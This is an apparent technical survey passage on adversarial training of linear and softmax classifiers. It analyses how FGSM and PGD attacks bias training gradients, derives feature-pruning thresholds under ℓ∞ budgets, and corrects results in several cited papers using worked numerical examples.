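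For an example with m = 5, a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 and an attack step size of 1, each raw gradient step lowers the margin by the slope s(m), which starts at 0.0067. After ten steps the margin is still about 4.93. With an ℓ2 budget of ε = 1, a single normalised step would lower it to 4, which takes about 95 raw steps. The slope is 0.0072 at 4.93 and 0.018 at 4, so after ten raw steps the example has only about 40% of the influence on the weights that it would have after the normalised step. The raw attack also shrinks the weights much less, because it moves the input by only 0.07. An example with m = −5 moves almost the full distance in one raw step. Confidently correct examples therefore contribute nearly clean gradients, and the problem grows during training, because larger weights raise the margins of correct examples and shrink their slopes exponentially.

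Raw steps also move each feature in proportion to its weight, so under an ℓ∞ budget a feature with a small weight is the last to reach the limit. In the worked example, the weak feature has moved by only 0.15 when the strong one has moved by its full 0.3. Stopping there gives the step (0.236, −0.017) on the weights, which lowers the weak feature's weight at about a quarter of the correct rate.

A large enough step size solves both problems. In a binary linear classifier, an oversized step is harmless because it points in the right direction and the projection brings the input back to the worst case. But the step size needed varies widely. With the same weights, using up an ℓ2 budget of 1 in one step requires a step size of 2 for an example with m = 0 and about 149 for one with m = 5.

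Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, asked whether PGD needs the sign function at all. They compared three attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255 and seven steps, tuning each attack's step size separately:

| Attack | Network's accuracy | Pixels at the edge of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with signs | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| PGD with raw gradients | 44.54% | 59.1% |
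| Raw gradients, unclipped running total | 42.88% | 70.6% |

The last row shows their own attack, which lets a running total of the gradients grow past the budget and clips only the copy that it feeds to the network. This preserves the relative sizes of the gradients. Across the networks they tested, the attack was at least as strong as sign-based PGD, with an advantage of at most about 1.2 percentage points.

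When an iterative attack on a binary linear classifier starts from the clean input, clipping the total perturbation once at the end gives the same result as clipping after every step, because each feature always moves in the same direction. Any gain from clipping only once when attacking a network therefore comes from gradients that change direction between steps.

Yang and colleagues argue that gradient signs work well because they produce larger moves, and they support this with a theorem for networks with one hidden layer. The theorem gives an upper bound on the rise in loss per step, and this bound grows with the size of the move. The bound allows larger moves to raise the loss more but doesn't prove that they do.

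Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, keep the raw gradient but change the loss that the attack maximises. The usual logistic loss ℓ(m) is an upper bound on the classifier's error (after suitable scaling), and raising an upper bound needn't cause an error. They reflect the loss about the origin, which gives

−ℓ(−m) = −ln(1 + e^m).

The attacker's loss is steepest where the classifier is confidently right. For the example with m = 5, the first raw step now lowers the margin by 0.993 instead of 0.0067, and the second step uses the rest of the budget. The defender still trains on the ordinary loss at the perturbed input.

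They prove a guarantee for this attack on two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which include linear classifiers as a special case. If some shift within an ℓ2 budget makes a linear classifier misclassify, the ordinary loss slope at that shift is at most twice the slope at the best point PGD finds, plus 4ε²/(αT) for T attack steps of size α. The step size may not exceed 1/‖w‖₂², so larger weights need more attack steps for the same guarantee. The bound is loose for linear classifiers. In the example, the added term is 2 after two steps, even though the attack is already exact by then and no logistic slope can exceed 1. The bound is useful in the nonlinear case, where no closed form is available. In their experiments on networks, reflecting the loss did not significantly change the trained models' performance.

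### Hinge loss above the threshold

The hinge loss is flat for margins above 1, so the input gradient there is zero. FGSM and PGD from a clean start therefore leave these examples unchanged, however many steps PGD takes. Both attacks give the same training gradient, but it is wrong because it omits examples with margins between 1 and 1 + ε‖w‖₁. An exact attack would push those margins below 1, so the examples would contribute to the gradient.

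The worked example has m = 1.05, just inside this band. The correct step under the hinge loss is (0.7, −0.2), but both attacks produce (0, 0). Training against either attack stops as soon as every clean margin exceeds 1, whereas minimising the robust loss requires every margin to reach 1 + ε‖w‖₁ if the data allow it. The defender measures a loss of 1 − m + ε‖w‖₁ when m is just below 1 and 0 when m is just above 1, so a tiny change in the weights can switch an example's whole contribution on or off.

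A random start helps only if it pushes the margin below 1, after which PGD continues to the worst case. This happens in 5 of 12 starts in the worked example, but it becomes rare with many features because random shifts mostly cancel. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an attacker can lower the margin by 1, but a random start typically changes it by about 0.02. PGD would therefore fail to find the worst case for almost every example with a margin of 1.1.

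The remedy is to attack the score margin directly, or any decreasing loss whose slope is never zero, and then compute the hinge gradient at the resulting input. This works because the same shift is also a worst case for the hinge loss. Reflecting the hinge loss would let the attack move examples with m above 1, but it would create a new flat region below m = −1. The attack would no longer move the badly misclassified examples in that region, so their gradients would lack the shrinkage term.

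Rounding can cause the same problem for the logistic loss. If software computes the slope in single precision as 1 minus the probability of the correct label, the slope becomes exactly zero once m exceeds about 17.

### More than two classes

Softmax regression extends logistic regression to several classes. Each class k has its own weight vector w_k and intercept, and its probability p_k is proportional to the exponential of its score. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p_t, where t is the true class. Its gradient with respect to the input is

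Σ_k p_k·w_k − w_t,

a formula that *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) uses to explain why FGSM doesn't take the most direct route to an error here. With two classes, the gradient is always a multiple of the difference between their weight vectors, and the binary identity applies. With three or more, the probabilities change as the input moves, so the direction can change as well.

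Suppose the true class has weights (0, 0), class A has (5, 1) and class B has (0, −3.5). The clean input is at the origin, where the intercepts give the three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order. The perturbation budget is ε = 1 under ℓ∞.

1. The input gradient is 0.3·(5, 1) + 0.1·(0, −3.5) = (1.5, −0.05). FGSM takes the signs and moves to (1, −1), where the loss is 3.52.
2. Small sign steps set off in the same direction. The first feature helps only class A, so A's probability rises faster than B's.
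3. The second component of the gradient is p_A − 3.5·p_B. It turns positive once p_A exceeds 3.5 times p_B, which happens near (0.31, −0.31).
4. From there PGD raises the second feature and ends at (1, 1), where the loss is 5.31. This is the worst case: the loss is convex in the input, so its maximum is at a corner of the box, and the other three corners have lower losses.

Because of the turn, PGD needs 18 steps of size α = 0.1 to reach (1, 1), whereas ten would be enough in the binary case. It also gets there with larger steps, for example in three steps of size 1.

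The weight gradient for class k is the perturbed input multiplied by p_k, or by p_k − 1 for the true class. The two attacks give:

| Class | Gradient at FGSM's point (1, −1) | Gradient at PGD's point (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True | (−0.970, 0.970) | (−0.995, −0.995) |
| A | (0.807, −0.807) | (0.995, 0.995) |
| B | (0.163, −0.163) | (0.00002, 0.00002) |

A descent step subtracts these gradients, so training on either attack lowers class A's weight on the first feature. On the second feature, FGSM training raises class A's weight and lowers the true class's weight, while PGD training does the reverse. FGSM training therefore increases the weakness that the worst-case attack exploits. At (1, 1), its harmful changes to the weights on the second feature exactly cancel its useful changes to those on the first, so the updated weights leave every class's score there unchanged. Only the update to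 the intercepts lowers the loss at the worst case. The cancellation is exact because there are only two features and the clean input is at the origin. With more features, the two attacks would usually perturb many of them in the same direction, and their gradients would be more similar.

Neither an error count nor a measure of how far the gradient turns would reveal this. The classifier predicts class A at both points, and the gradient barely turns. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close a model is to linear by the cosine between its input gradients at nearby points, where 1 means perfectly linear. Between the clean input and FGSM's point, the cosine is 0.996. The sign function causes the problem by turning a gradient component of −0.05 into a full-sized move in the wrong direction. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1, a single normalised gradient step, which doesn't use signs, reaches a loss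 of 4.29, close to the maximum of about 4.42.

For any one feature, FGSM and PGD always agree if the weights of the wrong classes all lie on the same side of the true class's weight. If the weights were independent draws from one continuous distribution, this would happen with probability 2/C for C classes, or 1 in 5 for ten classes. The attacks can also agree when this condition fails, for instance when one wrong class is far more probable than the others.

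Iterative attacks can also fail when there are several classes. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, point out that the loss of a linear classifier is convex in the input, so gradient ascent from different starting points can end at different maxima. They drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input feature. Where an error was possible, PGD with two random starts found one in 96.16% of cases. The rate fell to 92.39% when the attack could reach only one wrong class.

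Their remedy is to run one attack per wrong class, each maximising that class's score minus the true class's score. Each difference is linear in the input, so each attack is exact, and together the attacks find an error whenever one exists. They also find the largest value of the margin loss, the highest wrong score minus the true one.

This is not always enough for training on cross-entropy. Suppose the true class again has weights (0, 0), the wrong classes have (3, −0.1) and (−0.1, 3), and all intercepts are zero. The class-by-class attacks end at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both with a loss of 3.15. The loss is higher at (1, 1), 3.62, because both wrong scores are high at once, though neither is quite at its maximum. The correct weight gradient for cross-entropy is therefore the one at (1, 1). Ribeiro and colleagues leave a multiclass version of their solver to future work, but note that the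 problem can be split into binary ones. The identity then holds for each binary classifier separately.

### Training with an inexact attack

Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, study how errors in the attack accumulate over a training run. They measure stability by how far the final weights can move when one training example changes; a stable algorithm tends to do about as well on new data as on its training data. For a convex loss, T steps of size η and n training examples, their upper bound is proportional to

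Lη√T + LηT/n + κΔηT,

with a cap set by the size of the region that contains the weights. Here L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, κ limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the input, and Δ is the largest distance between the perturbation used and an exact one. Each step can add an error of up to κΔη, and in the worst case these errors all point the same way. For the last term to stay below the middle one, Δ has to be less than L/(κn), so larger datasets call for more accurate attacks.

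For a binary linear classifier with the logistic loss and an exact attack, Δ is zero and the last term of the bound vanishes. The bound can exaggerate the harm of a weak attack. A PGD run with Kα = 0.9ε has a large Δ for the budget ε, but it is an exact attack for the budget 0.9ε, where the same bound applies with Δ = 0. Training is then as stable as with an exact attack at ε, but it targets a smaller budget. The bound suits the softmax example better, because FGSM's point there is not the worst case of any smaller box. The bound does not cover the hinge loss, because that loss's gradient jumps at m = 1 and so no finite κ exists.

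Xing and colleagues also name near-zero input gradients as a source of instability, because a zero gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. In a binary linear classifier with the logistic loss, the direction stays well defined however small the gradient gets, so the problem arises only through rounding. With the squared loss, it arises even without rounding, because raising and lowering the margin are equally good attacks at m = 1. Xing and colleagues propose adding Gaussian noise to the weights and inputs before computing the attack, which makes such ties unlikely, and they prove that this improves stability for linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss.

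Mianjy and Arora assume that some direction separates the classes with a Euclidean margin larger than the budget. They show that SGD then finds weights with a small average loss slope on the perturbed inputs, whatever attack the defender uses within the budget, even one that leaves every input unchanged. A low loss on the defender's own perturbed examples therefore doesn't show that the classifier is robust. To prove robustness, Mianjy and Arora also need the guarantee for their PGD attack.

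### How often the exceptions matter

We can work out algebraically which examples the attacks fail on, but not how many of them occur in a real training run. For the hinge loss, that number depends on how many examples have margins between 1 and 1 + ε‖w‖₁, which changes as the weights change. For softmax regression, it depends on the trained weights and on how the probability is spread over the wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues' experiments with random classifiers show that PGD's failures are not isolated cases, but this result may not carry over to trained weights, which aren't random.

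Losses are the easiest thing to compare in practice, but similar losses do not guarantee similar gradients. While Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, the average PGD loss stayed within 5% of the average FGSM loss until catastrophic overfitting began. This suggests that the two attacks were about equally strong until then, but it is weaker evidence that their gradients matched. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images, the final losses were close together, but the perturbations were far apart, typically at angles near 90°. Perturbed inputs that differ this much can produce different weight gradients even when their losses are equal.

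## The expected weight update over a data distribution

A single perturbed example can push a weight either way, so what a classifier learns over many SGD steps depends mostly on the average push. Under an ℓ∞ attack that lowers the margin to m′, the learning signal for weight i is the average of the single-example step:

E[s(m′)·(yx_i − ε·sgn(w_i))].

With the linear loss the slope is always 1, so this equals a_i − ε·sgn(w_i). A positive weight then grows if the feature strength a_i exceeds the budget ε and shrinks if a_i is smaller. With the other losses the slope also depends on x_i, so the two factors can't be averaged separately. Chalasani and colleagues prove that most of the simple rule still holds.

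### The theorem

They make three assumptions:

- The loss is convex and never rises with the score margin. This covers the logistic, hinge, exponential and linear losses but not the squared loss.
- Each feature is centred midway between its two class means, so that yx_i averages a_i in both classes.
- Given the label, the features in some group S are independent of all the features outside S. Features inside S may depend on each other.

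Let s̄ = E[s(m′)] be the average slope on the perturbed inputs, and let u_i be the expected update of weight i at step size 1. If every weight in S is zero, then for each feature in S

u_i = s̄·a_i.

If at least one of them is not zero, the theorem bounds a weighted average over the group:

Σ w_i·u_i / Σ|w_i| ≤ s̄·(Σ w_i·a_i / Σ|w_i| − ε),

where all the sums run over S. The left side is positive when the group's weights move away from zero on average. The fraction on the right is the group's aligned strength, which is positive when the weights mostly have the same signs as their features' strengths. The two sides become equal in the limit as the weights in S go to zero. For a single feature with a positive weight, the bound is just u_i ≤ s̄·(a_i − ε).

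Their version has no intercept, but adding one changes nothing, because yb is a constant once the label is known.

We prove this for one feature with w_i > 0; the negative case is symmetric. Let Z = yx_i − ε be the feature's contribution to the attacked margin m′ per unit of weight, and let R be the rest of the margin. Then m′ = w_i·Z + R, and the expected update is E[s(w_i·Z + R)·Z].

1. Because of the centring, Z has the same mean in both classes, z̄ = a_i − ε.
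2. The update exceeds s̄·z̄ by E[(Z − z̄)·s(w_i·Z + R)], so the task is to show that this is never positive.
3. Put z̄ in place of Z inside the slope only. Within each class Z and R are independent and Z − z̄ averages to zero, so E[(Z − z̄)·s(w_i·z̄ + R)] = 0. Subtracting it from the expression in step 2 changes nothing.
4. That leaves E[(Z − z̄)·(s(w_i·Z + R) − s(w_i·z̄ + R))]. When Z is above its mean, the margin is higher, and for a convex loss the slope is then the same or lower. When Z is below its mean, the reverse holds. The product is never positive.

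The slope and yx_i have a covariance of zero or less. The examples on which a feature helps most have higher margins, so they get less weight in the expected update.

The gap between the two sides can be large. Suppose the classifier has one feature, yx is 1.5 or −0.5 with equal probability (so a = 0.5), ε = 0.3, and the loss is logistic:

| Weight | Expected update | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
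| 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.099 |
| 0.39 | 0.000 | 0.096 |
| 1 | −0.137 | 0.092 |

The weight settles at 0.39, compared with 0.91 in clean training, but the bound hardly changes over the whole range and doesn't show where the weight stops growing. Chalasani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and analyse one SGD step because they consider the final optimum too hard to characterise.

There is only a partial version of the result for three or more classes. One classifier per class is trained on a shared perturbed input, and a single perturbation can't always lower every classifier's margin. The multiclass version therefore assumes that all features are independent given the label. It also adds a rather contrived condition on the data, which includes the requirement that no feature takes values just above ε.

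### Weak, strong and misaligned weights

The paper's supplement reads four cases off the theorem:

- Weights at zero grow in the direction of their features' strengths. The budget affects this only through s̄.
- Misaligned weights, whose signs disagree with their features, shrink at a rate of at least s̄·(ε + |a|).
- Aligned weights on weak features, with |a| below ε, shrink at a rate of at least s̄·(ε − |a|). This is how adversarial training prunes features that clean training would keep.
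- Aligned weights on strong features grow while they are small, up to a point that the theorem doesn't locate.

According to the supplement, these effects should also fade as the classifier fits the data and s̄ falls. As with the effective L1 penalty, they fade only if the classifier fits the attacked examples.

Adversarial training can shrink misaligned weights more slowly than clean training does, because the attack also changes the slopes of the loss. The supplement's claim that it shrinks them faster assumes that other things are equal. Take the hinge loss, one feature with weight 1, and yx equal to −3 with probability 0.4 and 1.1 with probability 0.6, so that a = −0.54. In clean training only the misclassified examples have a non-zero slope, and the expected update is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. An attack with ε = 0.3 pushes the correctly classified examples below the hinge threshold, so they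 now add a positive term to the update, which becomes 0.4 × (−3.3) + 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.84. The attack slows the correction even though it lowers the theorem's upper bound from −0.22 to −0.84, so comparing the two bounds doesn't show which update is larger.

If S contains every feature, there are no features outside it and the independence assumption is empty. The theorem then gives, for any dependence between features,

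Σ w_i·u_i ≤ s̄·(Σ w_i·a_i − ε‖w‖₁).

So if no feature is stronger than ε, the expected step never increases the length of the weight vector to first order.

### The feature threshold

Whether a feature's weight should stay at zero depends on the robust loss on both sides of the kink at zero. The theorem's update there is s̄·a_i only because it sets sgn(0) to 0, and this can suggest that every feature with some strength will get a nonzero weight.

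Hold the other weights fixed and suppose feature i is independent of the other features given the label. When w_i = 0, the margin doesn't contain x_i, so the slope and yx_i can be averaged separately. If w_i moves up from zero, the expected robust loss changes at the rate

−s̄·(a_i − ε),

and if w_i moves down from zero, it changes at the rate s̄·(a_i + ε). Neither move lowers the loss exactly when |a_i| ≤ ε, provided s̄ is positive. The robust loss is convex in the weights, so this local condition is enough. If |a_i| ≤ ε, then the best classifier without feature i is also a best classifier with it.

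The threshold doesn't depend on the loss, the other weights, how common each class is or how noisy the feature is. At ε = 0.3, a feature with yx_i = 0.1 on every example gets no weight even though it predicts the label perfectly, because the attacker can reverse it on every example. A very noisy feature with a_i = 0.5 is kept. Units do matter, because rescaling a feature without rescaling its budget can move it across the threshold.

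Under the same independence assumption, an L1 penalty of strength λ keeps w_i at zero when |a_i| ≤ λ/s̄, where s̄ is now the average clean slope. This threshold rises as the fit improves and s̄ falls, while the threshold under attack stays at ε.

An ℓ2 budget sets no threshold that a single feature must exceed to get weight. When other weights are non-zero, the ℓ2 norm is differentiable at w_i = 0, so any feature with a_i ≠ 0 gets non-zero weight.

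For Gaussian data, the threshold appears in the final classifier. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) finds the linear classifier with the lowest error under an ℓ∞ attack when two classes have Gaussian features. Its weights are the soft-thresholded class means. Soft-thresholding moves each mean towards zero by ε, and sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than ε. With means a = (1, 0.1) and ε = 0.3, the weights are proportional to (0.7, 0). The logistic loss gives the same direction. With independent features of variance 1 and equally common classes, its robust minimiser is (1.4, 0), compared with (2, 0.2) for the clean loss.

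The same threshold determines the budget a defender needs against some kinds of data tampering. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) models a third party who strengthens the weak features in the training data before the defender sees them. If a weak feature has strength 0.1 and the tampering adds 0.2, the defender needs a budget of 0.3 to remove the feature. The paper proves that with any smaller budget, the classifier relies on all of the weak features.

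Chalasani and colleagues consider the alternative of discarding weakly correlated features before training. If the features are independent and the cut-off is ε, this would remove the same features as the attack. They object that filtering has no robustness guarantee and that the preprocessing must be rerun for every cut-off. Filtering also does not shrink the weights of the remaining features.

Sparse weights also appear outside the theorem's assumptions. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that ℓ∞ attacks produce sparse solutions in linear regression with squared loss. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks as the budget goes to zero and the amount of data grows. For a linear classifier, their limiting problem picks, among the classifiers with the lowest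 clean loss, one that minimises ‖w‖₁ plus a multiple of ‖w‖₂, where the ‖w‖₂ term comes from weight decay. This selection is a different mechanism from the threshold, which disappears as ε goes to zero, and it has no effect if only one classifier minimises the clean loss. Their theorem also concerns an objective that matches adversarial training exactly for some losses but only loosely for others.

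### When learning stops altogether

A large enough budget puts every feature below the threshold. For a classifier without an intercept, w = 0 minimises the expected robust logistic loss exactly when |E[yx_i]| ≤ ε for every feature. This needs neither independence nor centring. Since ℓ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

E[ℓ(m − ε‖w‖₁)] ≥ ℓ(Σ w_i·E[yx_i] − ε‖w‖₁).

If |E[yx_i]| ≤ ε for every feature i, the argument of the logistic loss on the right side is at most zero for every w. The loss falls as its argument rises, so the right side is at least ℓ(0), which is the loss at w = 0. If some feature has |E[yx_i]| > ε, giving it a small weight with the same sign as E[yx_i] lowers the loss.

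With an intercept, the condition becomes |a_i| ≤ ε, regardless of where the features are centred or how common each class is. When every feature meets this condition, the attacker can move both class means to the same point, and the best classifier ignores the input and always favours the more common class. For a = (1, 0.1), the weak feature drops out at ε = 0.1 and learning stops at ε = 1. Under an ℓ2 budget, all the features drop out together when ε reaches the Euclidean length of a, which is about 1.005 here.

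The robust logistic loss can have its minimiser at w = 0 even when a nonzero weight would classify most attacked examples correctly. Suppose yx is 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 0.4. At ε = 0.5, any positive weight classifies 90% of the attacked examples correctly, but w = 0 still minimises the robust logistic loss because the few examples at −5 incur such large losses when the weight is positive.

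Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) prove a related result for softmax regression with K ≥ 3 classes and no intercepts in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. They show that as ε grows, so does the set of directions in weight space along which scaling the weights down to zero minimizes the adversarial loss. Once ε is large enough, this set contains every direction, and training produces a constant classifier.

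Their proof has a gap, though the conclusion is right. For given weights, it shows that an attack with

ε ≥ (ln(K − 1) − (w_k − w_t)·x) / ‖w_k − w_t‖∗

raises the loss to at least ln K, the loss at zero weights. Here t is the true class and k is the wrong class whose weight vector is farthest from w_t. With three or more classes, this budget grows without limit as the weights shrink towards zero, so it doesn't supply one budget that works for all weights. A simpler argument does. If ε is at least the norm of x, the attacker can move x to the origin, where all classes have equal probability and the loss is ln K whatever the weights are. For a dataset, the largest input norm is therefore enough.

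If the classes are equally common, the attacker needs a much smaller budget. By the same use of Jensen's inequality as above, zero weights then minimise the expected robust loss if the attacker can move every class mean to one common point. For two classes, that point is the midpoint between the means, and the budget needed is again the largest |a_i|.

Liu and colleagues treat binary logistic regression separately and fix the dual norm of w at 1, on the grounds that the length of w doesn't affect predictions. The length does affect the logistic loss, though, and fixing it rules out w = 0, so this kind of failure can't appear in their binary analysis.

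They also found that deep networks got stuck near their initial weights under large budgets, and they tried raising ε from a small value during training. On MNIST with a final budget of 0.4, a cosine schedule for ε reduced a small convolutional network's error under PGD from 8.58% to 6.64%. For a linear classifier, such a schedule may speed up training, but it can't preserve a feature below the threshold. The robust loss at the final budget is convex, so the schedule can't lead to a better minimum.

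### A weak weight that never settles

In practice SGD doesn't hold a weak weight at zero. Take the linear loss, a = (1, 0.1), ε = 0.3 and step size 1, start at w = 0 and follow the expected updates:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Weak weight | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

After the first step, the strong weight grows by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 per step. The weak weight falls by 0.2 when it is positive and rises by 0.4 when it is negative. It therefore cycles through 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, and has the correct sign at two of every three steps.

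The share follows from the fact that the weight doesn't drift away. If it is positive for a share p of the steps, its average update is p·(a − ε) + (1 − p)·(a + ε), and setting this to zero gives

p = (ε + a)/(2ε),

or 0.4/0.6 here. Random sampling makes the path irregular but leaves this share unchanged in the long run, because the average update must still be zero.

With step size η, the expected updates keep the weak weight between −η(ε − a) and η(ε + a), and its average over time is about ηa. A smaller step size therefore keeps the weak weight closer to zero. Even at step size 1, it soon becomes negligible compared with the strong weight, since after 100 steps the strong weight is 70.3 and the weak one is at most 0.3.

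### Gaussian data and very large budgets

If all features are weak, no weight grows large, and the classifier consists entirely of the small weights left by the cycling. Hayes (2020) studies this case in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*. The data have two equally common classes with means μ and −μ, where every entry of μ is positive, and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each feature. Hayes argues that gradient descent on the linear loss tends to end with positive weights however large the budget is, and that positive weights give the lowest possible error.

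The argument is correct in one dimension. Hayes gives an example with μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and a step size of ½ in which the weight is positive in five steps out of six, which matches the formula for p. The share of steps with a positive weight exceeds one half for every ε but, as Hayes acknowledges, falls towards one half as ε grows. At ε = 20 it is 52.5%.

With σ = 1, Hayes obtains 84.06% test accuracy after training at ε = 20, close to the maximum of 84.13%. This result is less impressive than it looks, because every positive weight gives the same predictions in one dimension. The accuracy shows only that the weight was positive when training stopped. A negative weight would have given about 16%, and the expected accuracy over random stopping times is about 52%.

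The claim that positive weights are optimal is false in more than one dimension. The best classifier weights the features in proportion to μ, and the accuracy of any other w is Φ(w·μ/(σ‖w‖₂)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With μ = (1, 1) and σ = 1, the weights (1, 0.01) are both positive but give an error of 15.6%, while equal weights give 7.9%. In the proof, Hayes treats "μ·x is positive" as equivalent to "x is positive", which makes sense only when x is a single number. Hayes also claims that any positive weights become accurate as the number of features grows, which is false if one weight dominates the rest.

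The weights are also unlikely to all be positive at the same time. Under the linear loss, each weight's path depends only on its own feature, so the weights move independently. At ε = 1.5μ, each weight is positive 83% of the time, so 100 weights are all positive about once in 80 million steps.

Yet Hayes did find high accuracy with 100 features. The reason is averaging. A classifier with many features of equal strength doesn't need every sign to be right, only enough of them. If each weight is spread evenly over its range of −η(ε − μ) to η(ε + μ), its mean is ημ and its standard deviation is ηε/√3. Ignoring sampling noise, this predicts accuracies close to those in Hayes's experiments with μ = σ = 1:

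| Budget ε | Each weight positive | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy Hayes found (linear loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 83% | over 99% | perfect |
| 2 | 75% | over 99% | perfect |
| 4 | 62.5% | over 99% | perfect |
| 10 | 55% | about 89% | 80–90% on average |

This description doesn't fit the hinge loss. At ε = 10, the accuracy of the classifier trained with hinge loss swung from 0% to 100% during training, far more than it would if its 100 weights moved independently.

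These classifiers are not robust, and Hayes does not claim that they are. Once ε exceeds every entry of μ, the average attacked margin is negative for every non-zero w, so every such classifier misclassifies more than half of the attacked examples. The robust logistic loss has its minimum at w = 0. The classifier's accuracy on clean data comes from the optimiser overshooting that minimum in a slightly favourable direction, and the weights would shrink towards zero if the step size did.

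By contrast, Hayes trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at budgets of about half and all of the pixel range, and its accuracy never rose above chance (10%). Hayes concludes that findings from simple Gaussian models may not carry over to realistic data. The warning is reasonable, but the two cases are more similar than their accuracies suggest. In both, the budget is too large for training to fit the attacked data. The linear classifier looks successful because its 100 features all point the same way with equal strength.

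Hayes also points out that a classifier trained with the linear loss can't learn an intercept. The expected update for b is E[y], which is zero when the classes are equally common, so b doesn't change on average. The example works only because the two class means are centred on zero.

### Correlated features

Without independence, the slope and yx_i stay entangled even at w_i = 0. If the other weights are at their best values, w_i = 0 is optimal when

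|E[s(m′)·yx_i]| ≤ ε·s̄.

The left side is a feature strength weighted toward examples that are hard for the classifier. It can be much larger or much smaller than s̄·|a_i|.

A feature with zero strength can be essential. Let x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, where the noise n is +2 or −2 at random, independently of the label. Then a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. The second feature is independent of the label, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise. With weights (1, −1), every clean margin is 1 and every attacked margin is 1 − 2ε, so the classifier is correct on every example for any budget below 0.5. With x₁ alone, half of the examples have a margin of −1 before any attack. At w = (1, 0), ε = 0.3 and the logistic loss, the left side of the condition is 0.72 and the right side is 0.13, so the second weight moves away from zero even though its feature's strength is far below the threshold. From w = 0,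 the expected first SGD step moves only the first weight, and the second begins to move once the slopes differ between examples.

A strong feature can also get no weight. Suppose x₂ = 0.8·x₁, with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, and enough noise in x₁ for the best weight on it to be finite and positive. At that weight, E[s(m′)·yx₁] = ε·s̄. The corresponding value for x₂ is only 0.8·ε·s̄, so its weight stays at zero even though its strength a₂ is well above the budget ε. Using x₂ instead would require a weight 1.25 times as large for the same score, which would increase the attacker's effect on the margin by the same factor. The theorem holds for x₁ and x₂ as a group, but it then bounds only the weighted average of their updates and doesn't distinguish the useful feature from the redundant one.

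## Training on perturbations that are not recomputed

A defender can save computation by attacking the training set once, or once every few epochs, and training on the result. The shifts then fit an earlier weight vector v, not the current weights w. Under an ℓ∞ budget every example carries −εy·sgn(v), which stays put while w moves, so it acts as a permanent feature of the data. The feature strengths become

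a_i − ε·sgn(v_i).

If a_i = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and v_i is positive, the feature's new strength is −0.2. Assuming, as before, that the features are independent given the label, a classifier fitted to these data learns a negative weight for this feature, even though its strength on clean data is positive. Recomputed perturbations would have driven this weight to zero.

The gradient on one example is

−s(m − ε·w·sgn(v))·(yx − ε·sgn(v)).

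While w and v have the same signs, this equals the perturbed gradient of the robust loss, so recomputing the perturbations would not change the gradient. Once weight i changes sign, the shift in feature i makes the example easier to classify. The score margin is 2ε|w_i| above its worst-case value, and the shrinkage term pushes w_i away from zero.

The worked example has yx = (1, 0.1), w = (1, 0.5), ε = 0.3 and the logistic loss. If the second weight was negative when the defender ran the attack, the perturbed input satisfies yx′ = (0.7, 0.4), its margin is 0.9, and the step is (0.202, 0.116). The weak feature's weight then rises more than four times as fast as in clean training, whereas a fresh attack would make it fall.

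When the perturbations are fixed, the training gradient is the exact gradient of the average loss on the perturbed data. It is biased relative to the gradients of both the clean loss and the robust loss. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply, because the perturbations are not the worst case for the current weights w. If the loss decreases with the margin, the average loss on the fixed data is never greater than the robust loss at the same weights, but training can lower it while the robust loss rises.

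Under an ℓ2 budget, a fixed perturbation loses its effect gradually as w turns. If w has turned by an angle θ since the attack, the old perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂·cos θ. At 10°, that is still 98.5% of the reduction from a recomputed perturbation, though the two perturbations differ by 17% of their length.

### Full refits and the linear robustness game

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study what happens if the defender fits the classifier completely before recomputing the perturbations. They treat training as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a perturbation for every example within an ℓ∞ budget ε, and the other chooses the weights w of a linear classifier without an intercept. The payoff is the average hinge loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂². The features are independent given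 the label y, and feature i has mean yμ_i, so μ_i is its strength. They call a feature non-robust if |μ_i| ≤ ε.

In each round, the attacker chooses the worst-case perturbation against the previous weights, and the classifier then chooses its best response to the shifted data. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight, the attack moves its class means past each other, or at most onto each other when |μ_i| = ε, so the refitted weight is zero or negative. Likewise, a negative weight becomes zero or positive.

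The swings are easy to compute for the logistic loss on the Gaussian data of the previous section, with strengths (1, 0.1), variance 1 and ε = 0.3. The best weights are twice the shifted means:

| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | (2, 0.2) | 75.1% |
| Refits 1, 3, 5, … | (1.4, −0.4) | 71.3% |
| Refits 2, 4, 6, … | (1.4, 0.8) | 69.4% |
| Minimiser of the robust loss | (1.4, 0) | 75.8% |

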